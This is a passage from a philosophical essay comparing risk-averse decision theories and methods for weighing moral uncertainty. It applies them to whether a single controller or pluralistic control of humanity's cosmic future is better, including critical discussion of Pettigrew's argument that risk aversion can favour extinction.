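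The case for pluralistic control is strongest when owners with independent values divide the universe, because the evaluator gains safety without giving up any expected value. If each owner has a one-in-four chance of having the right values, the risk-weighted value is 0.17 with ten owners and 0.06 with one.

### Weighted-linear utility

In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) agree with Buchak that expected utility theory rules out some reasonable preferences, but they think Buchak's theory has two faults.

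One is that it violates *betweenness*, the condition that tossing a coin to choose between two equally good options is just as good as either. With r(p) = p², a guaranteed future worth 0.04 is as good as a 20% chance of 1. But a coin toss between those two has a risk-weighted value of only 0.024, because it leaves a 40% chance of nothing and just a 10% chance of 1. The evaluator would give up some value to avoid tossing a coin between two arrangements they consider equally good.

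The other fault is that the theory discounts a gamble for risk by the same proportion however much is at stake. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of 1, with 0 otherwise, is valued at half its expected value. So is a 50% chance of 0.01, although hardly anything is at stake.

Williamson and Bottomley prefer *weighted-linear utility*. Each outcome v gets a positive weight w(v) that depends on how good it is, instead of where it ranks, and the value of a gamble is a weighted average:

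WLU = Σ p·w(v)·v ÷ Σ p·w(v)

This is expected value if all weights are equal, and the evaluator is risk-averse if worse outcomes have larger weights. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) attributes this form of preference to a 1983 paper by Chew and notes that it always satisfies betweenness.

As an illustration, suppose a future of value v has weight w(v) = 1.5^−v. The weight then falls smoothly from 3/2 for a future worth −1 to 1 for extinction and 2/3 for a best feasible future. These weights give the following results for the three gambles.

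| Gamble | Expected value | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Weighted-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller: 20% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Controller: 10% chance of −1, 70% of 0, 20% of 1 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Pluralistic control: 5% chance of −1, otherwise 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The second controller is still only slightly worse than extinction, but the evaluator now prefers the harmless controller to pluralistic control, so the two theories disagree about that choice. Under these weights, an even chance of value 1 loses 20% of its expected value, while an even chance of value 0.01 loses only 0.2%.

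The break-even rule changes too. If extinction has a weight of 1 and the best feasible future a weight of w, pluralistic control must guarantee more than

k = w/(1 − p + pw)

of the controller's expected value. With w = 2/3, that is 71% when the controller's chance is 20% and 67% when it is 1%. However small the chance becomes, the figure never falls below w, so this evaluator never gives up more than a third of expected value. Greater fragility still makes them give up slightly more, but it doesn't lead them to accept next to nothing.

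A lower w would make the evaluator more cautious, but w has a lower bound. Imagine a prospect that is almost certain to be worth −1, with a tiny chance of extinction. Replacing extinction with a best feasible future, at the same probability, should be an improvement, but under the formula it is an improvement only if w is above 1/2. If the worst possible future were nine times as bad as the best is good, w would have to be above 0.9, and the evaluator could never give up more than a tenth of expected value to avoid a controller who does no harm. So anyone who uses this theory and thinks the future could be vastly worse than extinction must be nearly risk-neutral about missing the best outcomes, however cautious they are about the terrible ones.

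### Humanity's part of the universe

All these calculations cover only humanity's future. If other civilisations exist far away, a risk-averse evaluator could instead apply the risk function to the value of the whole universe, and much of the discount would disappear.

Suppose our uncertainty about how well the rest of the universe is going follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is ten times the value of our best feasible future. With the risk weighting r(p) = p², a controller with a 20% chance of success would then add about 0.195 to the risk-weighted value of the universe, compared with 0.04 when the evaluator considers humanity alone. The evaluator would give up only about 2% of expected value for certainty. Under this weighting, a gamble is worth the expected value of the worse of two independent draws, and which draw is worse nearly always depends on how the rest of the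 universe did, not on whether humanity succeeded.

This depends on the rest of the universe being independent of what happens here. If controllers elsewhere go wrong for the same reasons, for instance because reflection doesn't lead anyone to the right values, then we would tend to fail when they do, and the risk would not average out. An evaluator could also decide to care only about the difference humanity makes. They would then refuse the act in the earlier example, which might add 11 or subtract 9, because the risk-weighted value of the difference is −4, even though going ahead would improve the universe's prospects.

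### Preferences that reverse

The oldest objection to these theories is that dropping independence makes people's choices incoherent over time. The choice between a controller and pluralistic control is an example.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nearly everyone will converge on the right values, in which case the future will be worth 1 whoever holds power. If they don't converge, pluralistic control will certainly produce a future worth 0.05, while a controller has a 20% chance of producing one worth 1 and otherwise produces one worth 0. Before anyone knows whether people will converge, the controller offers a 60% chance of 1, with a risk-weighted value of 0.36. Pluralistic control offers an even chance of 1 or 0.05, with a risk-weighted value of about 0.29, so the evaluator prefers the controller. But if the evaluator then learns that people will not converge, they prefer pluralistic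 control, at 0.05 against 0.04.

The evaluator knew in advance that they might get this news and what they would think if they did. Someone who maximizes expected value prefers the controller at both stages. The reversal would be especially serious here, because a person who has handed over total control can't take it back. With r(p) = p², the reversal happens whenever the value of pluralistic control without convergence is between 0.04 and about 0.147. Weighted-linear utility also violates independence, but with the weights above the reversal happens only when that value is between about 0.143 and 0.146.

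Defenders of risk-averse theories reply that independence is doubtful, and point to a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mogensen describes a version with a hundred lottery tickets. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that 89 tickets that paid $1 million under both options now pay nothing. Under independence, this change shouldn't matter, so no expected-utility maximiser who cares only about the prizes can have both preferences. Buchak's theory permits both. If utility is the square root of the money in millions and r(p) = p², the sure million is worth 1 and the first gamble 0.99, and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.022 and the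 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

The puzzle shows that many people violate independence, but it doesn't show that doing so is rational. Some think people would correct these preferences if someone explained the inconsistency. Stefánsson (2018) examined what seemed to be the strongest axiomatic argument that even moderate risk aversion is irrational, and found that it assumes something that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should already doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. The dispute is open, and an evaluator who isn't sure which side is right should probably give up less expected value than the risk-weighted formula recommends.

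### Which risk function

Even if some risk aversion is rational, the theory doesn't determine how much. Buchak derives a person's risk function from their preferences, much as economists derive a utility function, so it can differ between people. A person may also be risk-seeking, for example with r(p) = √p. A 1% chance of the best feasible future is then worth a tenth of that future's value, and pluralistic control would have to guarantee ten times the controller's expected value to be equally good.

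Asking people about familiar gambles won't settle how much expected value to give up either. Compare r(p) = p² with a function that equals p/2 up to p = 1/2 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both give a weight of 1/4 to an even chance, so two people with these functions agree about every 50–50 gamble. But they disagree about a controller with a 1% chance of success. The first would accept pluralistic control if it guaranteed 1% of the controller's expected value, while the second would require 50%.

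The break-even point depends on the values r takes at small probabilities, where people's intuitions are weakest. A defender of risk aversion can reply that utility functions are no less arbitrary, and that nobody rejects expected utility because people value things differently. But a person's utilities at least reflect what they care about. It is hard to see what would make one of these two functions the right one for deciding how the universe should go. Without an answer, evaluators can use the rule to work out what their attitudes imply, but not how much expected value they *ought* to sacrifice.

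### When extinction looks better

In a paper previously titled *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew argues that even moderate risk aversion can favor human extinction. The argument is aimed at longtermists, who believe the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that this future goes well.

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can give to a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or to one that works toward a quiet, painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the worst, just as many people live in constant misery for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. The other two are a middling future, which is by far the most likely, and extinction within a century.

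| Future | Value, in wonderful years of life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so reducing the risk of extinction has a higher expected value. But with r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one's rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then counts almost five times as much as the happy one, and the donor should help to end humanity. Someone this risk-averse would choose 35 certain new species of bird over an even chance of 100, which doesn't seem extreme. The function r(p) = p² is even more risk-averse. With r(p) = p^1.1, the donor should instead reduce the risk of extinction.

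Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction but is more sensitive to other changes. If art, science and similar achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one any worse, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 would favor survival. A donor with an exponent of 1.6 would not, even if the happy future were eight times as good. The result can also fail if both charities spend part of the money on improving the future humanity would have if it survived.

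Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to the second charity, and is undecided about what to conclude. Many readers will conclude that the argument contains a mistake, possibly in the risk function. The same function that favors pluralistic control, even when that means giving up nearly all expected value, also makes extinction look attractive. With r(p) = p², a pluralistic future worth 0.2 is worse than extinction if it has more than about a 9% chance of being worth −1 instead. If the ordinary result is worth only 0.05, a 2.4% chance is enough. Someone who appeals to risk aversion only when it favors sharing power is applying it inconsistently.

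Several replies leave some risk aversion in place. One is to reject total hedonism, which Pettigrew uses to assign values, though Pettigrew argues that the problem survives most changes. People do want humanity to continue, for example, but presumably not in endless misery. Another reply is that morality may forbid causing extinction even if extinction would be better. MacAskill similarly separates hoping for a gamble from imposing it on everyone. This second reply blocks the recommendation to cause extinction, but the evaluator would still think extinction was good news.

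*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a response to Pettigrew, points out that a risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to end humanity before it faces them. In the gambles above, removing the 5% chance of disaster from the pluralistic future raises its expected value by 0.06 and its risk-weighted value by about 0.12. A risk-averse evaluator therefore has about twice as much reason as a risk-neutral one to support enforceable bans on creating terrible things. This doesn't answer Pettigrew completely, since some dangers may be impossible to reduce, but reducing the others is a much better option for the evaluator than hoping for extinction.

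### Choosing on behalf of other people

People may be free to take risks with their own lives that they shouldn't take with anyone else's. Whoever chooses between a single controller and pluralistic control chooses for everyone, so perhaps they should be more cautious than they would be for themselves.

Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should follow their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In an example that Mogensen describes, an acquaintance has either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave some pain in either case. If you don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of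 the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. r(p) = p² is within that limit, since it counts the worse half three times as much. Buchak applies the principle to decisions that mainly affect future generations, whose attitudes nobody knows.

Pettigrew defends a weaker principle, which gives more cautious people's attitudes extra weight but not a veto. In one example, eight climbers are roped together, and the leader, who can't consult the others, has to decide whether to go on. Five would want to continue and three to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a fall would badly injure everyone and the more cautious climbers' attitudes should count for more. But because the cautious have no veto, a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are risk-averse enough to reject them. One way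 to combine attitudes is to average everyone's risk functions, giving more weight to those of the more cautious.

Averaging across people with different attitudes to risk changes the break-even rule substantially. Suppose half the population is risk-neutral and half has the risk function r(p) = p², where p is the controller's chance of success. With equal weights, the group's function is (p + p²)/2. To break even, pluralistic control must then guarantee a fraction (1 + p)/2 of the controller's expected value, which is never less than half. Even if the cautious half gets three times the weight, the fraction never falls below a quarter. As long as risk-neutral people have some say, the group won't give up nearly all the expected value for certainty, however small the controller's chance of success.

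Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's attitudes supports either principle when the long-term future is at stake. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p². The toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so someone who applies a risk function to total welfare will choose it. But each person values the toss at only 2.75, so both would refuse it. Applying even a very cautious risk function to the total can therefore impose a gamble that nobody affected by it wants. Respecting their attitudes would mean assessing the gamble from each person's point of view first and then adding up the results.

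That is very hard to do for people who may never exist because, Mogensen argues, a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they are never born. One could assess each person's prospects on the assumption that their population comes to exist, and then weigh the possible populations against one another. In Mogensen's example, this method lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.55 merely because one of its outcomes includes an extra person with a life worth living. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our actions affect future people's attitudes to risk. A controller could fill the universe with beings who love taking risks, but their approval would hardly justify the gamble that created them.

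If only the goodness of outcomes matters, as consequentialists think, it is also unclear why other people's feelings about risk should change what one ought to do. One could even argue for less caution when choosing for others, because a trustee who picks a safe but mediocre future deprives them of most of the value they could have expected, while someone who turns down a gamble with their own money bears the cost alone.

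Another limit of Pettigrew's principle is that it calls for extra caution only where somebody might be harmed. If one holiday destination is sure to be very good and another might be either good or wonderful, Pettigrew thinks a traveller does nothing wrong by choosing the second for a more cautious companion. Many futures in which a controller misses the best outcomes are like the holiday that turns out only good. A ruler who builds a common-sense utopia and leaves the other galaxies empty has achieved almost nothing on a linear view, but has harmed nobody. Other failures would leave people enslaved or create vast numbers of suffering beings. Concern for others is a good reason to give extra weight to those failures, but a much weaker reason to accept a lower expected value just to avoid missing the best outcomes.

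The case for respecting people's attitudes to risk is clearest for people alive today, because their existence is not in doubt. Most of them would gain little from what happens in distant galaxies, but they would be the first to live under a controller who turned out to be cruel. They could reasonably reject the gamble on their own behalf. On a linear view, their welfare is a tiny part of what is at stake, so this objection carries much weight only if the duty to avoid imposing such risks on them does not depend on the total value of the future.

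## How uncertainty between moral views changes the answer

How much we lose by sharing power depends on which moral view is correct, and few people are certain of one. Risking common-sense utopia for something much better may make sense on a linear view, but it would be reckless on an easygoing one. Someone who thinks either view might be right has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision can matter more than their attitude to risk.

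### Why moral views lack a common unit

The best-known proposal is to choose the option with the highest average value across moral views, weighting each view by your *credence* in it, meaning how probable you think it is. Philosophers call this *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons to choose an option. It treats moral uncertainty the same way expected value treats uncertainty about facts.

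But an average needs a common unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare this to the problem economists have in comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Alice's and Bob's preferences alone don't show whether Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka. Similarly, suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. The policy is wrong according to average utilitarianism but right according to total utilitarianism, because total wellbeing doubles. Neither theory implies whether adopting the policy if average utilitarianism is true would be a worse mistake than rejecting it if total utilitarianism is true.

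The choice of unit can by itself determine which theory an evaluator follows. If the total and average theories get equal weight in worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions the stakes are far larger on the total theory. An evaluator would nearly always follow it, even if they thought the average theory much more probable. If the theories instead get equal weight at a population of 10¹⁰⁰, the evaluator would nearly always follow the average theory.

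A scale with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 is harmless within a single moral view. But averaging several views on that scale assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view.

### A safe option and a risky one

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought uses three kinds of utilitarianism, each with a credence of one third, to test ways of comparing moral views. On the *unbounded* view, value has no limit in either direction. The *upper-bounded* view limits how good the future can be but not how bad, and the *doubly bounded* view limits both.

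The evaluator has two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The last two columns of the table give the options' expected values, treating a near-best future as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. On each view's scale, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

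| View | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of the worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Doubly bounded | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper-bounded | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Forethought does not equate the safety-focused option with pluralistic control or the upside-focused option with a single controller, though that is a natural interpretation. The interpretation also makes both arrangements look better than they are. A 70% chance of a near-best future is far above even the most optimistic estimate for a controller chosen at random, which was 1 in 4, and powerholders who can threaten one another surely have some chance of producing a dystopia.

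The unbounded view adds 0.55 in favor of the upside-focused option, while the other two views add 0.17 and 1,000 in favor of the safety-focused option. The answer depends on how these amounts compare, so the safety-focused option isn't necessarily better overall just because more views favor it.

### Ways of setting a common scale

One method keeps extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, then averages the numbers in the table. Another makes the difference between the worst and best feasible futures the same size on every view, which shrinks the numbers for upper-bounded views by a factor of about 5,000 relative to the others. A similar method equalizes the difference between the worst future and extinction.

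A statistical method rescales the moral views so that they have equal *variance*, a measure of how widely a view's values are spread around their average. The evaluator calculates each view's variance using one fixed set of prior probabilities for the possible outcomes.

The *pairwise* method compares views two at a time, using something that should count equally on both. Bad things add up without limit on both the unbounded and the upper-bounded view, so Forethought suggests giving them the same weight on both. The worst future is then worth −10,000 on each, and the best is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the upper-bounded view. The upper-bounded and doubly bounded views differ only about bad futures, so good futures get the same weight on both. Together, the two comparisons put all three views on one scale.

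Each method has its own unit, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| What the method equalizes | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Favored option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | Safety-focused, by far |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside-focused |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside-focused |
| Variance | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Safety-focused, narrowly |
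| Pairs of views | 167 | 1,667 | Upside-focused, by far |

The variance result depends on Forethought's assumptions about how likely different outcomes are, and other assumptions can reverse it. Suppose the prior probability is 1% for a best feasible future and 50% for common-sense utopia, with extinction making up nearly all the rest. The upside-focused option scores higher, at 1.35 to 0.80, if the worst future has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the safety-focused option scores higher, at 0.81 to −0.83, if that probability is 1 in 10,000. Making the worst future less likely reduces the spread of the upper-bounded values, so a 10% chance of dystopia counts for more after rescaling.

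Attitudes to risk matter less here than the choice of scale. If the evaluator applies the risk function r(p) = p² within each view and then averages across views, the safety-focused option still wins by 0.48 to −633 when the scale fixes the values of extinction and the best future. On the pairwise scale, the upside-focused option still wins by 367 to 9. This much caution changes which option wins only where the scores were already close, as when the scale fixes the values of the worst and best futures.

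### Which scale to trust

Forethought rejects all three methods that fix two outcomes, because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If that future must still be worth 1, the value of anything of a known size, such as a flourishing solar system, falls to less than a billionth of what it was. A discovery in astronomy would therefore lead the evaluator to nearly ignore the unbounded view in ordinary decisions. These methods also imply that, on the unbounded view, the discovery makes control of the whole universe no more important, which is hard to believe.

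Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise a different objection to giving each moral theory the same range of value between its worst and best outcomes. In their example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have the same range, lying is as bad under the ban as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only one in a hundred million.

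They think a good method should satisfy a *principle of equal say*, which means that theories with equal credence have equal influence over what a person does. They tentatively conclude that rescaling the theories to have equal variance does this best. The rescaling has to be done once across all the choices a person might face, because rescaling separately for each choice can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

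However, equal influence isn't obviously the right aim. As they acknowledge, theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and some may imply that more is at stake than others do. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's very demanding ethics of giving and Dudeism, a self-described religion, modeled on a film character, that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Most of this person's time and money should presumably go to the poor, but equal influence would give taking it easy as much weight as saving lives.

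The pairwise method lets the stakes differ between moral views, but it relies on judgments about which values two views share. A defender of the upper-bounded view could object that the best feasible future is nearly as good as anything could be, and shouldn't count for only a ten-thousandth as much as it does on the unbounded view. The method does give a sensible result for common-sense utopia, which is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two.

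### How reliable the controller must be

The three views agree if the upside-focused option's chance of a near-best future falls from 70% to 10% and the other 60 percentage points move to extinction. The option is then worth 0 on the unbounded and doubly bounded views and about −1,000 on the upper-bounded view. The safety-focused option is better on all three, so it is the better choice whichever scale is used. This would still be true if the controller's harmless failures led to common-sense utopia instead of extinction, since the upside-focused option would then be worth about 0 on the unbounded view, 0.64 on the doubly bounded view and −999 on the upper-bounded view.

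The methods therefore give different answers only when the controller is fairly reliable. The table shows how likely the upside-focused option must be to produce a near-best future in order to win, if its only other possible outcome is extinction. The variance row uses the prior that gives the worst future a probability of 1 in 1,000.

| What the method equalizes | With a 10% chance of dystopia | With no chance of dystopia |
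|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | No chance is high enough | 53% |
| Worst to best | 61% | 41% |
| Variance | 56% | 20% |
| Pairs of views | 25% | 5% |

Even on the most favorable scale, a controller with a 10% chance of creating a dystopia needs slightly more than a 1-in-4 chance of success. A random controller's chance, roughly estimated at 1 in 230, is too low in every cell of the table. It is also lower than the safety-focused option's 5% chance of producing a near-best future.

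How heavily bad things are weighted matters about as much as how reliable the controller is. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives a personal estimate that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should weigh roughly 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. On an otherwise unbounded view, if this weighting makes the worst future 4 to 10 times as bad as the best is good, the value of the original upside-focused option ranges from 0.3 down to −0.3. It has the same value as the safety-focused option at a ratio of 6.5, which is within MacAskill's range. So even with a 70% chance of success, the case for the controller is uncertain.

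The same concern can count against sharing power. If 1% of the safety-focused option's probability moved from common-sense utopia to dystopia, its average score would fall from 0.53 to about −33 on the scale that fixes the values of extinction and the best future. Extinction would then rank above both options, which is another reason to doubt that scale.

### Whether the unbounded view should weigh most

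Forethought finds the variance and pairwise methods most plausible. On both, the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is greater on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. Forethought tentatively concludes that the unbounded view should have the most influence when every option is better than extinction, but warns that comparisons between theories are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

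If this is right, someone who doubts that value is unbounded still has reason to care a great deal about near-best futures. Part of the argument is very reasonable. With no chance of dystopia, a 70% chance of a near-best future is worth 0.70 on the bounded views, and the safety-focused option is worth 0.77. The difference is only 0.07 on those views, so it makes sense to choose based on the unbounded view.

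The pairwise method goes much further. Under it, an evaluator with two thirds of their credence in the bounded views would give up a 95% chance of survival, and accept a 94.9% chance of extinction, to raise the chance of a near-best future from 5% to 5.1%. A credence of about 1 in 90,000 in the unbounded view would be enough to decide the choice between 0.70 and 0.77. If there is a 10% chance of dystopia, the unbounded view has somewhat less influence, because a great deal is then at stake on the upper-bounded view too. In the original example, the method favors the upside-focused option only if credence in the unbounded view is above about 8%, with the rest split equally between the other two views.

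This is a form of *fanaticism*, in which tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate a decision. Baker argues that bounded moral views can't prevent it, because the problem returns if the evaluator has any credence in an unbounded one. Equalizing the theories' influence prevents it but ignores real differences in stakes. Baker takes this dilemma as evidence against averaging across theories at all.

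The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts the fanatical conclusion. Suppose value is equally likely to be bounded or unbounded. Getting 10 billion units of value if it is unbounded seems better than getting 50,000 units if it is bounded. But on an unbounded view, a tiny chance of infinite value is better still, so it must also be better than the 50,000 units. In a comment, Michael O'Connor replied that value can't be counted like apples, and that even if it could, different theories needn't share a unit. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument doesn't need a general exchange rate between views, only a few cases where something good on one view clearly matters more than something good on another.

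That answer is fair, but the argument still depends mostly on the first comparison. Someone who assigns the same value to the best future on every view, and likewise to the worst, would deny that a unit of value matters equally whether or not value has a limit. The argument also implies more than a supporter of single control would want. If a minuscule chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite, then neither galaxies nor common-sense utopia matters to the choice between single and shared control. The choice depends only on which is likelier to produce something infinite, and nobody has any idea which that is.

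Even on a common scale, the unbounded view may not outweigh the others. Baker points out that any theory has *amplified* versions, which give the same verdicts but multiply all the stakes by some number, and that these are hard to rule out. A doubly bounded view with its stakes multiplied by a billion would outweigh the ordinary unbounded view. An amplified unbounded view could outweigh that one in turn, and the average would depend on credences that are almost impossible to justify.

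Forethought mentions another reason to give the unbounded view less weight. Before knowing what the world is like, someone who holds that view would most want influence in worlds where people can create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. To get it, they could give up nearly all influence in a world like ours. Nobody made such a bargain, so it is unclear why it should bind anyone, but it suggests that fairness between theories need not favor the unbounded view here.

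Bargaining could also replace averaging. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that a donor torn between two causes should divide the money in proportion to their credence in the moral theory behind each. But simple division can produce the worst result on either theory. In one of their examples, animals are trapped in two flooding mine shafts, and splitting the available bricks between the shafts kills them all. They therefore imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the representatives would agree to. This requires no common unit for comparing value across theories, and they argue that it avoids fanaticism.

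Space is easier to divide in this way than total control. As in the earlier trade, representatives of an easygoing view could take the Milky Way, and representatives of a linear view could take the other galaxies. An evaluator who reasons like this would want both a secure home galaxy and a serious attempt at the best outcomes elsewhere. Dividing resources suits that aim better than a single controller or one compromise for all of space, provided that some of the owners want the right things and nobody is allowed to build a dystopia.
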